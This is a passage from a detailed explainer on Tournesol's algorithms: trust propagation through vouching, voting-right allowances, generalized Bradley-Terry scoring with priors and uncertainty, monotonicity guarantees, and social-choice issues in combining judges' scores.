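| 20 | 0.026 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.610 |

A second vouch reduces what the first newcomer had by only about a seventh. But the total can never exceed 0.64, so vouching for thousands of fake accounts gains an attacker little more than vouching for a hundred.

### How trust spreads

The newcomer can then vouch for others, so the software has to compute everyone's trust together. It uses an algorithm called LipschiTrust, which the team adapted from EigenTrust, an earlier method for file-sharing networks. EigenTrust works much like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

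LipschiTrust first gives each account a starting trust based on its email address. In every round, it adds the trust each account receives from the accounts vouching for it to its starting trust, and caps the total at 1. The trust received is calculated from the vouching accounts' trust in the previous round. Each round reduces the maximum remaining error by a fifth. With 10,000 accounts, 124 rounds are enough to bring the total error below the project's limit of one hundred-millionth.

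An account has no trust unless a chain of vouches links it to a trusted address, so a thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other all stay at 0. A real person without a trusted address can build up trust, but slowly. They would need vouches from eight judges like the one above, each vouching for nobody else, to have as much trust as someone with an EPFL address.

Hoang and colleagues prove that one person's vouches can raise other accounts' trust by at most four times the voucher's own trust. To see where the four comes from, imagine an attacker with trust 1 who vouches for a huge number of fake accounts. Together, these receive at most 0.8. If each of them vouches for another huge group, that group receives at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the next at most 0.512. However long this continues, the total can't exceed:

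0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

Since nobody's trust can exceed 1, no one can control more than 4 units of trust through vouching, in addition to their own. Someone with trust 0.8 can control at most 3.2 this way. According to Hoang and colleagues, EigenTrust and its variants don't guarantee any such limit for a single account.

The limit applies to each voucher separately, so a group that controls ten trusted addresses can have ten times the influence of one. It is also fairly loose for a small site, because four units of trust would be a small fraction of the total on a video with 200 trusted judges but could be a majority on a video with three.

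### From trust to voting rights

If voting rights were equal to trust scores, most newcomers would have no influence. Tournesol's users asked for untrusted people to count for something, so the software gives them a limited share of the vote on each video. It does this in four steps:

1. It adds up the trust of everyone who has judged the video, counting private judgments at half weight.
2. It calculates how much extra voting right it can hand out beyond people's trust, which is 2 + 0.1 × the total from step 1.
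3. It finds a minimum voting right, up to 1, that would use up this allowance if everyone below the minimum were raised to it.
4. It gives each judge either their own trust or the minimum, whichever is higher, and halves the result for private judgments.

Suppose ten judges, each with trust 1, have judged a video. Their total trust is 10, so the allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. If fifty accounts with no trust also judge the video, they share the allowance and get 3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 each. If a thousand do, they get 0.003 each, so the attacker gains nothing by creating more accounts.

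How much protection this gives depends on the number of trusted judges. In the next table, each trusted judge has trust 1 and many accounts with no trust have judged the same video.

| Total trust of the trusted judges | Most that untrusted accounts can add | Their share of all voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

Fake accounts can therefore hold most of the vote on a video that few people have judged, but not on a widely judged one. This matters because, as of September 2024, the average Tournesol video had been in only about 11 comparisons, and several of those may have come from the same person.

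Another rule helps with obscure videos. Tournesol recommends a video only if its global score reaches 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. The global score is a kind of median that limits each judge's influence, and a total voting right of 2 can raise it to 19.6 at most. Hoang and colleagues conclude that at least three contributors must judge a video before Tournesol can recommend it. It also follows that accounts with no trust can't get a video recommended on their own, however many there are.

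An attacker with a single trusted address could bypass this rule under the 2023 settings. The address contributes 0.8 and raises the allowance for fake accounts to 2.08, for a total of 2.88. That would be enough to give a video that nobody else has judged a score of up to about 28.

The allowance also helps honest newcomers. If Nadia signs up with a Gmail address and judges a video alongside three professors, each with trust 0.8, the allowance is large enough to give all four a full voting right of 1. The restrictions take effect only when several untrusted accounts judge the same video, which is when an attack is more likely.

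Hoang and colleagues tested the whole system on simulated communities of 30 users, some of whom scored every item opposite to how a typical honest user would. With strict limits on each user's influence, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones, apparently even when most users were dishonest. (The paper says "a majority of trustworthy users", which seems to be a slip.) When most users were honest, however, looser limits gave more accurate scores.

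The simulation assumed that everyone with a trusted address was honest, so it didn't test what a corrupt or hacked institutional account could do. One theorem covers trust scores and others cover combining judges' scores, but Hoang and colleagues say they have no guarantee for the whole system.

### Who is on the list

Starting from institutional addresses favours people at universities and large organizations. The 2021 paper acknowledges that this excludes most potential contributors. The project addresses this with vouching and a minimum voting right, and the minimum in particular makes a real difference on videos with few judges. But vouches depend on personal connections, so they probably extend trust to people who resemble those who already have it. A lorry driver who doesn't know any academics is less likely to get a vouch than a professor's brother.

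A trusted domain also doesn't rule out fake accounts. A university administrator could create email addresses for people who don't exist, and the university might not notice.

Tournesol's managers decide by hand which domains to trust. They publish the list, so anyone can check it and complain about a strange entry, but outsiders can't overrule them. This gives the managers considerable power, because adding one badly run domain could let in any number of accounts that each start with high trust. The theorem about vouching wouldn't prevent this, since it limits what each trusted person can do, not how many trusted people there are. The 2023 paper calls for future work on a collaborative and secure way to govern the list. A rotating panel of contributors might be a reasonable start, though the project would have to choose the panel without using trust scores that depend on the list.

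### Private judgments

Tournesol's private setting protects people who might face retaliation, such as someone who recommends a video that criticizes their employer, but outsiders can't audit private judgments. A researcher can spot several accounts suddenly praising the same channel if their judgments are in the published data, while only the people who run the server can see the same pattern in private judgments. The 2023 paper calls private judgments a vulnerability for this reason.

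As a compromise, the platform gives private judgments half the weight of public ones. A professor with trust 0.8 would have a voting right of 0.8 in public but only 0.4 in private. This limits what a corrupt trusted account can do out of sight, but it also halves the influence of people who have good reason to be afraid of judging publicly.

Counting private judgments at half weight does little against a large group of fake accounts. In the earlier example, fifty accounts with no trust shared an allowance of 3 and got 0.06 each. If all fifty judge the video privately, the software counts their top-ups at half weight too, so the same allowance supports a minimum of 0.12. Halving that gives each account 0.06 again, so the attacker loses no influence by judging privately. Setting the minimum as if every judgment were public, and only then halving the weight of the private ones, would fix this.

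Privacy on Tournesol is also incomplete. The site doesn't offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results would look almost the same without any one person's data. Suppose only three people have judged a video, two of them publicly. Someone could calculate the score from the public judgments alone, compare it with the score on the site, and get a fair idea of whether the third person liked the video. They might not know who that person was, but an employer with a short list of suspects might be able to guess.

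## Turning one judge's comparisons into scores

The software computes a judge's scores from their comparisons before applying voting rights, which set how much those scores count. Some systems fit one set of scores to everyone's comparisons. Tournesol fits a separate set for each judge and combines them afterwards, so at this stage Nadia's scores depend only on her own comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

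The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two items' scores into the chance that a judge prefers one of them. If d is A's score minus B's score, then:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. When the scores are equal, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. The chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Chess ratings use the same idea.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judge's answers most probable. Software does this by minimizing a loss, the sum of −ln(p) over all the answers, where p is the model's probability for the answer the judge chose. The loss falls as these probabilities rise.

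Suppose Nadia compares A and B on four different days and prefers A three times. If p is now the chance of preferring A, the loss is:

loss = −3 × ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

| A's lead over B | Chance of preferring A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.77 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.19 |

As A's lead d grows, the loss from its three wins falls at a rate of 3 × (1 − p), and the loss from its one defeat rises at a rate of p. The total loss is lowest where these rates are equal, at p = 3/4. A is then three times as likely to win as to lose, so e^d = 3 and A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's.

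If A had won all four times, widening the gap between the scores would always reduce the loss, so A's best-fitting lead would be infinite. This is a serious problem for Tournesol, where most judges compare a given pair once and usually prefer one of the two videos.

The model also can't represent most slider answers. Its probabilities for A and B already add up to 100%, so the probability that Nadia answers "equal" is zero. The software would have to drop that answer or pick a winner at random, even though the answer is good evidence that the two scores are close. The model would also treat a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one.

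### A model for the whole slider

Tournesol's solution comes from *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024). Three of its four authors list the Tournesol association as an affiliation. The model starts with a root law, the assumed distribution of a judge's answers when two items are equally good. It then tilts that distribution towards the better item.

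Let r be the judge's answer, from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). If f(r) is the root law, then:

probability of answer r is proportional to f(r) × e^(r × d)

Different root laws produce different models. If the only answers are +½ and −½, each with a 50% chance when the items are equal, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The paper codes the two answers as +1 and −1, which halves the scores without changing their order. An unbounded, bell-shaped root law gives a model that other researchers have used for guesses about carbon footprints.

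Tournesol chose a uniform root law, under which a judge who finds two videos equally good is equally likely to leave the slider anywhere. The expected answer for a given lead is then:

expected answer = coth(d) − 1/d

where coth(d) = (e^d + e^−d) ÷ (e^d − e^−d). Tournesol's current slider has 21 positions, from 10 for one video through 0 to 10 for the other, so an answer of 0.5 means stopping at 5.

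| A's lead | Expected slider position | Chance that the slider ends on A's side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.1 towards A | 73% |
| 1.80 | 5.0 towards A | 86% |
| 3 | 6.7 towards A | 95% |
| 10 | 9.0 towards A | over 99.9% |

The last column is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the uniform version keeps that model's probabilities of winning and also predicts the margin. An answer of "equal" now moves the two scores closer together. If Nadia's only answer is halfway along A's side of the slider, the best-fitting lead is about 1.80, where the model's average predicted answer matches hers.

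The uniform assumption is hard to believe, because a person who thinks two videos are equally good will usually leave the slider near the middle. The choice of root law also affects the scores. Under one alternative in the paper, f(r) = ¾ × (1 − r²), which favours the middle, the same halfway answer would imply a lead of about 3.10. Much of the change is a stretching of the whole scale, which a later stage can undo, but the leads implied by answers near the ends stretch by a different amount from those implied by answers near the middle. Fageot and colleagues leave open how scores depend on the root law in general.

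### What the prior does

An answer at the end of the slider would still imply an infinite lead, because the expected answer never reaches 10. The model therefore includes a prior, which assumes, before the judge has compared anything, that scores follow a bell curve around 0. Scores far from 0 then add to the loss, so the software assigns them only when the judge's answers support them.

Hoang and colleagues give the weight that Tournesol uses for this penalty, 0.02, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7. The complete loss for one judge is:

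loss = 0.01 × (sum of squared scores) + sum over comparisons of [ln(sinh(d) ÷ d) − r × d]

where sinh(d) = (e^d − e^−d) ÷ 2. The first part is the prior, and the second measures how badly the scores fit the answers. This loss has a single lowest point, so there is only one best set of scores and a computer can find it quickly.

With just two videos, the prior places them at equal distances above and below 0. The best lead then satisfies:

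0.01 × d + expected answer = actual answer

The prior has little effect on moderate answers but a large effect on extreme ones. For the halfway answer, the lead shrinks from 1.80 to 1.71, so the videos score about 0.86 and −0.86. For an answer at the end of the slider, the lead is 10 instead of infinity, so the videos score 5 and −5. The lead is 10 because 0.01 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.

Tournesol's team chose the prior's weight by trying different values on the site's data. With a weight of 0.2, a video needed many comparisons to get a very high or very low score. With 0.002, the team worried that a video could get an extreme score from a single comparison. In the two-video case, an answer at the end of the slider would give a lead of about 3 with a weight of 0.2 and about 32 with 0.002. This method produces scores that look sensible, but it doesn't test whether they predict judges' next answers.

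Simulations also give mild support for using a prior. Fageot and colleagues made up 500 items with known scores, generated answers from the uniform model and checked how well the software recovered the scores. A light prior did slightly better than none. Finer sliders also reduced the error, with diminishing returns, and Tournesol chose 21 positions as a compromise between detail and simplicity. But both tests used simulated judges who behaved exactly as the model assumes, and gave each item about 100 comparisons, roughly ten times as many as the average Tournesol video has had from all judges together.

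### Three videos

The same method works for longer lists. Say Nadia has compared three videos: the painkiller lecture, the epidemiologist's vaccine explanation and the airport sketch. She put the slider at 5 in favour of the lecture over the explanation, and at 5 in favour of the explanation over the sketch, but she hasn't compared the lecture with the sketch.

At the lowest point of the loss, every video satisfies the same condition:

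0.02 × its score + sum of its expected answers = sum of its actual answers

Answers against a video count as negative. The explanation lost once by 5 and won once by 5, so its answers cancel and its score is 0. The lecture is a distance d above it, and the sketch is the same distance below. The lecture's score must satisfy 0.02 × d + expected answer = 0.5. This holds at d = 1.63, where the prior term, 0.02 × d, is about 0.03 and the expected answer is about 0.47.

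The lecture scores 3.27 above the sketch, so for the missing comparison the model predicts that Nadia would put the slider at about 7 in the lecture's favour. Suppose she now makes this comparison and puts the slider at only 3. Her answers for the lecture then add up to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The lecture's new score is about 0.89, because the terms on the other side of the equation then also add up to 0.8: 0.02 for the prior, 0.28 for the comparison with the explanation and 0.50 for the comparison with the sketch.

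| Video | Score after two comparisons | Score after three |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller lecture | 1.63 | 0.89 |
| Vaccine explanation | 0 | 0 |
| Airport sketch | −1.63 | −0.89 |

Nadia preferred the lecture in the third comparison, but its score nearly halved. Fageot and colleagues prove that a new answer widens the gap between two items only if it favours the leader more than the model predicted. The drop makes sense, since Nadia's answer implied that the lecture was less far ahead than her earlier answers suggested. It could still annoy a judge who meant to help the lecture, and it gives someone who only wants to promote a video a reason to skip comparisons the video would win narrowly.

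### How certain a score is

A judge's score of 0.86 for a video could come from one comparison or from thirty. The software therefore estimates the uncertainty of each score and gives the judge less influence on the video's global score when that uncertainty is high.

The method estimates each score's uncertainty using the part of the loss that measures the fit to the judge's answers, without the prior. It raises one video's score, holding the others fixed, until this part of the loss has increased by 1, which makes the judge's answers only 1/e, or about 37%, as probable as before. The change in the score is the upward uncertainty, and lowering the score in the same way gives the downward uncertainty. The two can differ considerably.

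| What the judge has answered | Video's score | Downward uncertainty | Upward uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win, slider at 5 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| One win, slider at 10 | 5 | 6.3 | Infinite |

If a video has won only one comparison, by 5, its true score could easily be negative. If it won that comparison by 10, its upward uncertainty is infinite because a higher score would fit the judge's answer even better. If it had instead beaten ten equally good videos by 5 each, its uncertainty would be only about 1 in each direction. A global score that ignored these differences would give one comparison as much weight as ten.

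Treating the other scores as fixed understates the uncertainty. Suppose Nadia has compared the lecture only with an obscure video, and has compared that video with no others. The obscure video's score is then as uncertain as the lecture's, and an error in it would carry over to the lecture's score. The rule is a heuristic with no proof that it gives the right range, and the 2024 paper lists the uncertainty of these scores as an open problem.

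### Why a better answer should never lower a score

If Nadia later moves the slider further towards the lecture, she will expect the lecture's score to rise. Monotonicity guarantees that it will at least not fall. Without this guarantee, an honest judge could lower a video's score by expressing a stronger preference for it, and might reasonably start giving tactical answers or ask the site to delete her data.

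The 2024 paper proves that when a judge changes an existing answer in a video's favour, the generalized model always raises that video's score, for any root law the paper allows. For example, if Nadia changed her third answer from 3 to 6, the lecture's score would rise from 0.89 to 1.41. The earlier drop from 1.63 doesn't contradict this, because Nadia had added a lukewarm answer rather than changed an existing one.

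The proof works out how every score changes when one answer shifts slightly from B towards A. It is easiest to follow through a comparison to heat, which is also used in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025). Each video is a room, and the change in its score is the room's temperature. The shifted answer is a pump that moves heat from room B to room A. Each comparison the judge has made is a wall between two rooms that lets heat through, and the prior lets a little heat escape from every room to the outside.

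Some room has to end up warmer than the outside, because the pump only moves heat around and the total change is zero. The warmest room loses heat to its neighbours and to the outside, so it can stay warm only if heat also comes in from somewhere. The pump delivers heat only to A, so the warmest room must be A, and A's score has gone up. The same argument shows that A's score rises by more than any other video's.

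Fageot and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the guarantee to judges who compare the same pair repeatedly, and to new answers at the end of the slider. Such an answer always favours the video by more than the model predicted, so it can't have the effect of Nadia's lukewarm answer.

### Scoring videos nobody has compared

The model so far can't usefully score a video the judge hasn't compared. The prior puts it at 0, even if it is the latest in a series whose other episodes she has always praised. By September 2024, Tournesol covered over 35,000 videos but had only about 19 comparisons per contributor, so this applies to nearly every video for nearly every judge.

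A natural solution is to calculate each video's score from its features, which are numbers describing properties such as its channel, length or subject. The software learns a weight for each feature from the judge's comparisons. It can then score any video whose features it knows by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

However, this can break monotonicity even in a simple case. Suppose the only relevant feature is the number of experts a video interviews. Video A has one, B has two and C has none. The current weight is 1, so A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 0. Nadia then says she prefers A to B. The model can reduce B's lead only by lowering the weight, say to 0.2, so A now scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4. A's score fell by 0.8 even though Nadia preferred it to B. C, which she didn't mention, stayed at 0, so A's lead over it shrank from 1 to 0.2.

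The problem is that B responds to the weight twice as strongly as A does. Fageot and colleagues look for sets of features that avoid it. Their main condition applies to a table of how much each pair of items overlaps in its features. Roughly, it requires any change in one item's score to spread to similar items as heat does, weakening as it goes. They call feature sets that meet this condition "diffusion embeddings" and prove that these always give monotone scores. The proof still works if the model also penalizes giving different scores to items known in advance to be similar.

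YouTube channels are one example. Each video belongs to exactly one channel, and its score is the channel's score plus a component specific to that video. Suppose Nadia has made one comparison, with the slider at 5, between videos from different channels, and that the prior treats the two components equally. The winner would score about 0.88, and every other video on its channel would score about 0.44, even though no one has compared those videos. This is a sensible first guess, but it also scores a good channel's occasional bad video too high at first.

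The guarantee often fails for arbitrary features. In experiments with random features, monotonicity was more likely with many features per item, and much less likely when items greatly outnumbered features, as they would on YouTube. Giving each item a personal component helped, and for a given pattern of comparisons and similarities, a large enough personal component always restores the guarantee. But the larger that component is, the less the model learns about one video from another.

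In simulations with 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model that combined features with personal components recovered the true scores better than one that used only features or only personal components. In another simulation, with 20 items in ten groups, knowing the groups greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. The researchers built the data so that features determined part of the score, and these results show what features can add in that case. The researchers didn't test how well a channel predicts what a real judge thinks of its next video. Hoang and colleagues listed this kind of generalization as future work for Tournesol's software in September 2024.

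### A weaker guarantee

A model can fail to raise the preferred item's score and still move that item up relative to the rejected one. In the example with the experts, A was 1 point behind B before Nadia's answer and 0.2 behind afterwards. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) calls this pairwise monotonicity and shows that it is far more common than the stronger property.

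They consider any model that learns by minimizing a loss based on differences between scores, including the neural networks behind language models. Their main theorem concerns adding one clear-cut comparison, with a very small weight, to a model already at a well-defined minimum of its loss. If the two items' scores respond differently to changes in the model's parameters, the gap between the scores moves in favour of the preferred item. For models that multiply features by weights, with a suitable prior, the result also holds when the comparison has full weight. Fageot and colleagues proved in 2026 that SCoRa, which treats ratings as comparisons with a learned threshold, also has this pairwise property.

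The condition for individual scores is much harder to meet. It requires that when the model nudges one item's score, no other score moves further in the same direction. This is very hard to satisfy with many items, and Bareilles and colleagues think it highly unlikely to hold for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses to each prompt.

Their experiment fits this view. They trained six versions of Meta's Llama language model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and recorded both scores before and after each training step. A step sometimes lowered the chosen response's score or raised the rejected one's. This illustrates the problem but doesn't test the main theorem directly, because the theorem describes a model that has finished learning and the experiment measured single training steps.

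The weaker guarantee isn't enough for a recommender, because a video competes with every other candidate for a place on the screen. Nadia's praise for A could push it below C and out of her feed even while it gains on B. A platform using features would do best to start with simple ones such as channels, where a proof covers individual scores, and add richer ones only if they improve predictions enough to justify the risk.

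### Careless answers and circular preferences

Monotonicity doesn't protect against bad answers. A video whose only comparison is a win at the end of the slider scores 5, but it would score −5 if the judge slipped and chose the other end. Other comparisons reduce the effect of such a mistake. For example, a video that has beaten ten equally good videos by 5 each scores about 1.80 above them. A mistaken defeat by 10 against an eleventh such video would reduce that lead to about 1.19, if the other scores stayed fixed and the prior had no effect.

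The 2024 paper proves that changing or adding one comparison can move a judge's scores by only a limited total amount, provided the slider has ends and the model has a prior. With the bell-shaped root law, whose scale is unlimited, a single absurd answer could move the scores without limit. The theorem guarantees little in practice for Tournesol, whose prior is so light that the limit is well over 100.

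Persistent carelessness is harder to spot. The loss uses a judge's answers only in the terms r × d. Adding these terms together is the same as multiplying each video's score by its net total of answers for and against, then summing over the videos. The scores therefore depend only on which pairs the judge compared and on each video's net total. If someone moves the slider at random, the answers for and against each video mostly cancel out, and all the scores end up near 0. After 24 such comparisons per video, the uncertainty would be only about 0.5. The software would treat these scores the same as those of a careful judge who found all the videos about equally good.

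Cycles disappear in the same way. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 5, every video has a total of 0 and all three score 0. The scores and their uncertainties are the same as if the judge had answered "equal" three times.

Circular answers can also produce an ordinary-looking ranking. Nadia's three answers gave the lecture a total of 8, the explanation 0 and the sketch −8. Another judge could prefer the lecture to the sketch by 9, the sketch to the explanation by 1, and the explanation to the lecture by 1. This judge's answers are circular, but they give the same totals and therefore the same scores of 0.89, 0 and −0.89.

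The software could distinguish the two judges by comparing each answer with the expected one. Nadia's answers are each about 2 slider positions away from the expected ones, and the other judge's are each about 4 away. Tournesol's published method doesn't appear to include this check, which would be easy to add and could help identify people who aren't paying attention. But the check shouldn't automatically reduce anyone's influence, because some sensible ways of choosing also produce cycles.

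### Scores that depend on the company a video keeps

One judge's scores always average 0 across the videos that judge has compared, because the comparisons contain only differences and the prior places the centre at 0. If Nadia compares two superb lectures and puts the slider at 5, they score 0.86 and −0.86. If another judge compares two dreadful videos and gives the same answer, those get the same two scores. The superb lecture Nadia rated lower then scores below the dreadful video the other judge preferred.

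Videos with no comparisons cause a related problem, because they also score 0. According to Hoang and colleagues, most videos that people rate on Tournesol are high quality. If the software used these raw scores, it would treat a random YouTube video as equal to the average video that a judge chose to compare.

The number of comparisons also affects a video's score when a judge uses the ends of the slider. A video that beats one other video by 10 scores 5. If it beats ten videos by 10 each, and the judge makes no other comparisons, it scores about 21, even though the judge gave the same verdict each time. An enthusiast can therefore raise a favourite's raw score by comparing it with many bad videos.

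A judge's tendency to give extreme or moderate answers has a similar effect. If Nadia had answered 10 in all three of her comparisons, the lecture would have scored 8.66 instead of 0.89 and the sketch would have scored −8.66, but the order of the videos would have been the same. Averaging her raw scores with those of a more restrained judge would then give her nearly ten times as much influence on the result, even if both had the same voting rights.

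## Combining the scores of many judges

A platform can turn many people's comparisons into one ranking in two ways. It can pool the comparisons and fit a single Bradley-Terry model to them, as if one person had made them all. Or it can use each judge's comparisons to score the videos separately, as Tournesol does, and then combine the judges' scores. When judges disagree, the two procedures can put different videos first.

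### Two rankings from the same judgments

Suppose 100 judges compare every pair of three videos, A, B and C. Sixty rank A over B over C, and forty rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

A pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores place B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. These scores give B a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of the judges prefer A. One score per video can't fit all three results exactly, and B's perfect record against C raises B's score.

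We now score the videos separately for each judge, giving 1 to the judge's favourite, 0 to the middle video and −1 to the last. A's median score is 1, because 60 judges put it first. B's median is 0 and C's is −1, so A wins.

The result depends on both the separate scoring and the median. If the platform averaged the same individual scores instead, B would get 0.4 and A 0.2, so B would be first again.

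The pooled result matches the Borda count, the voting rule that WeBuildAI used. Under this rule, a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, so B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the two orders always match given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. A pooled Bradley-Terry model then ranks items by their average chance of beating the others, which gives the same order as the Borda count.

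So a platform that pools its data has chosen a voting rule, even if nobody there meant to. Under this rule, including C makes B win, even though no judge prefers C to B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Someone who wanted to promote B could therefore upload more videos like C. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions work from 2025 showing that suitably reweighting the comparisons can protect a pooled model against near-duplicates.

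Judges can also gain by lying. If 21 of A's 60 supporters pretended that B was their least favourite, B would drop to 119 points and A would win with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive as a weakness of training on pooled comparisons.

But there is a case for B as the winner. Every judge puts it first or second, while 40 put A last, and many people would rather recommend a video that nobody ranks last. Pooling also makes better use of scarce data, since a judge who has made only one comparison can contribute without needing reliable scores of their own.

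### What social choice theory asks of a ranking

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into a collective decision. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, used it to test pooled models against two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one item to another, the ranking should too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should produce that ranking.

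In the example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on all three pairs, so the pooled model fails the second requirement. It meets the first as long as it can assign any score to each item.

A model that calculates scores from items' features can rank one item above another even when every voter prefers the second. Ge and colleagues prove this with six items that form three pairs of near-twins, one of which the fitted model puts in the wrong order. Most of the model's loss comes from comparing items that differ a lot, so the fitted feature weights suit those comparisons and happen to misorder the two near-twins. A recommender that uses features to score videos nobody has compared could make the same mistake.

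Ge and colleagues propose a replacement based on Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Their version picks the ranking closest to Copeland's that the features allow, and it never overrides a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a feature-based model that breaks the two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry version and performs better.

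Taking the median of individual scores doesn't guarantee majority rule either. Suppose three judges score two videos:

| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Video B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three judges prefer A, but B has the higher median.

These requirements consider which items each person prefers, but not how strongly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead analyzes how much average benefit a rule can lose. It assumes that each person assigns every item a value between 0 and 1 and compares items according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter, β, sets how strongly differences in value affect the answers.

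With β = 5, someone who values one item at 0.5 and another at 0 will choose the first about 92% of the time. If they valued the first item at 1, they would choose it about 99% of the time. The preference is twice as strong, but the answers hardly change, so a group that would benefit enormously from an item counts for little more than a group that would mildly enjoy it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grants less, which spares the majority a slight annoyance but deprives the minority of information they badly need.

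Gölz and colleagues calculate that with a β of 5, many items and one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average value, and a pooled Bradley-Terry model guarantees only about 16%. These are worst cases, built from carefully chosen populations, and the loss would probably be much smaller with an ordinary group of judges.

The same paper gives a reason to keep judges separate. Enough repeated comparisons from one identified person would reveal how much that person values each item, and a platform could then add up these values across people. Tournesol has about 19 comparisons per contributor, which is far too few for this, although contributors can use its slider to state directly how strong a preference is. Pooling is also riskier when the pairs aren't independent random draws, because the possible loss then has no limit. Tournesol's judges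 choose their own pairs, so this would be a serious concern if the site pooled its data.

### Putting judges on a common scale

When each judge's comparisons are scored separately, that judge's scores centre on zero, so someone who compares only excellent lectures gives about half of them negative scores. Pooling avoids this problem. Judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed an algorithm called Mehestan to correct both the spread and the position of each judge's scores. (Tournesol's president, Hoang, is one of the paper's four authors.) It relies on videos that two judges have both scored. The paper gives an example with four videos, here called W, X, Y and Z, and judges who agree perfectly but use different numbers:

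| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion they share | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First judge's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | not seen |
| Second judge's scores | not seen | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Second judge, after halving the spread | not seen | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second judge, after also subtracting 2 | not seen | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Both judges have scored X and Y. The gap between these videos is 2 for the first judge and 4 for the second, so halving the second judge's scores makes the gaps equal. The second judge's scores for X and Y are then each 2 higher than the first judge's, so subtracting 2 makes them match. The combined scores for the four videos are −3, −2, 0 and 1. Each is 1 lower than the shared opinion of that video, so all the gaps between videos are correct.

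Stretching each judge's scores to run from 0 to 1 would be simpler, but X would then get a score of 1/3 from the first judge and 0 from the second, even though they agree about it. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method of adjusting each judge's scores separately can reliably recover a unanimous opinion when judges score different videos.

Mehestan compares each judge with all the others who have scored suitable videos in common, rather than with one standard judge. Each comparison produces a proposed correction to that judge's scores. Mehestan averages these corrections after pulling extreme ones towards the middle, so a single dishonest judge can't change anyone else's scale much.

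If all judges share one opinion, Mehestan provably recovers it under two conditions. Any two judges must have scored at least two of the same videos, with each judge giving the two different scores. Each video also needs enough judges, and the number that is sure to suffice is:

(8 ÷ L) × (largest gap between two videos ÷ smallest gap)²

L is the resilience parameter, which limits how far one judge can move a result. Tournesol sets L to 0.1 when it combines scores. With that value, the four videos in the table would need about 1,280 judges each. Fewer may work in practice, but the guarantee does not cover a video with five judges.

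Allouah and colleagues also tested Mehestan on 150 simulated judges and 300 items. The honest judges all shared one opinion, but half of them skipped many of the best items and the other half skipped many of the worst. Mehestan recovered the shared opinion well when judges had scored enough items. When they had scored very few, it did worse than rescaling each judge's scores to run from 0 to 1, because too few judges had items in common.

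Tournesol's data are extremely sparse. In September 2024, the average contributor could have scored at most about 38 of more than 35,000 videos, or roughly 0.1%. In one of the simulations, honest judges scored about 8%.

Hoang and colleagues adapted the algorithm to handle this. Tournesol first aligns up to 100 of its most active trusted judges with one another, then fits everyone else to them. It also accounts for the uncertainty of each score. It estimates a judge's spread using only pairs of videos that the judge has clearly separated, with a gap between the scores of at least twice the sum of the relevant uncertainties.

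This rule is hard to satisfy. If a judge's only comparison is a win at the end of the slider, the gap between the two scores is 10, but the rule requires about 25. Many casual judges probably have no usable pairs, so the software can't correct their spread. It can still correct their position, which requires only one video in common with a reference judge.

Because people mostly compare good videos, the software then shifts everyone's scores together so that only about 15% are below zero, the score of an unjudged video. In effect, the team assumes that 15% of the videos on Tournesol are worse than a random YouTube video. They chose this figure by looking at how different values changed the distribution of scores, not by measuring it. Finally, the software divides all the scores by a measure of their overall spread, which stops a few enormous scores from setting the scale.

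### A median that one judge can barely move

Once the scores share a scale, the software can combine them. An average is easy to manipulate, since one judge can move it anywhere by giving an extreme score. The ordinary median resists this when a video has many judges, but if a video has only one judge, the median is that judge's score.

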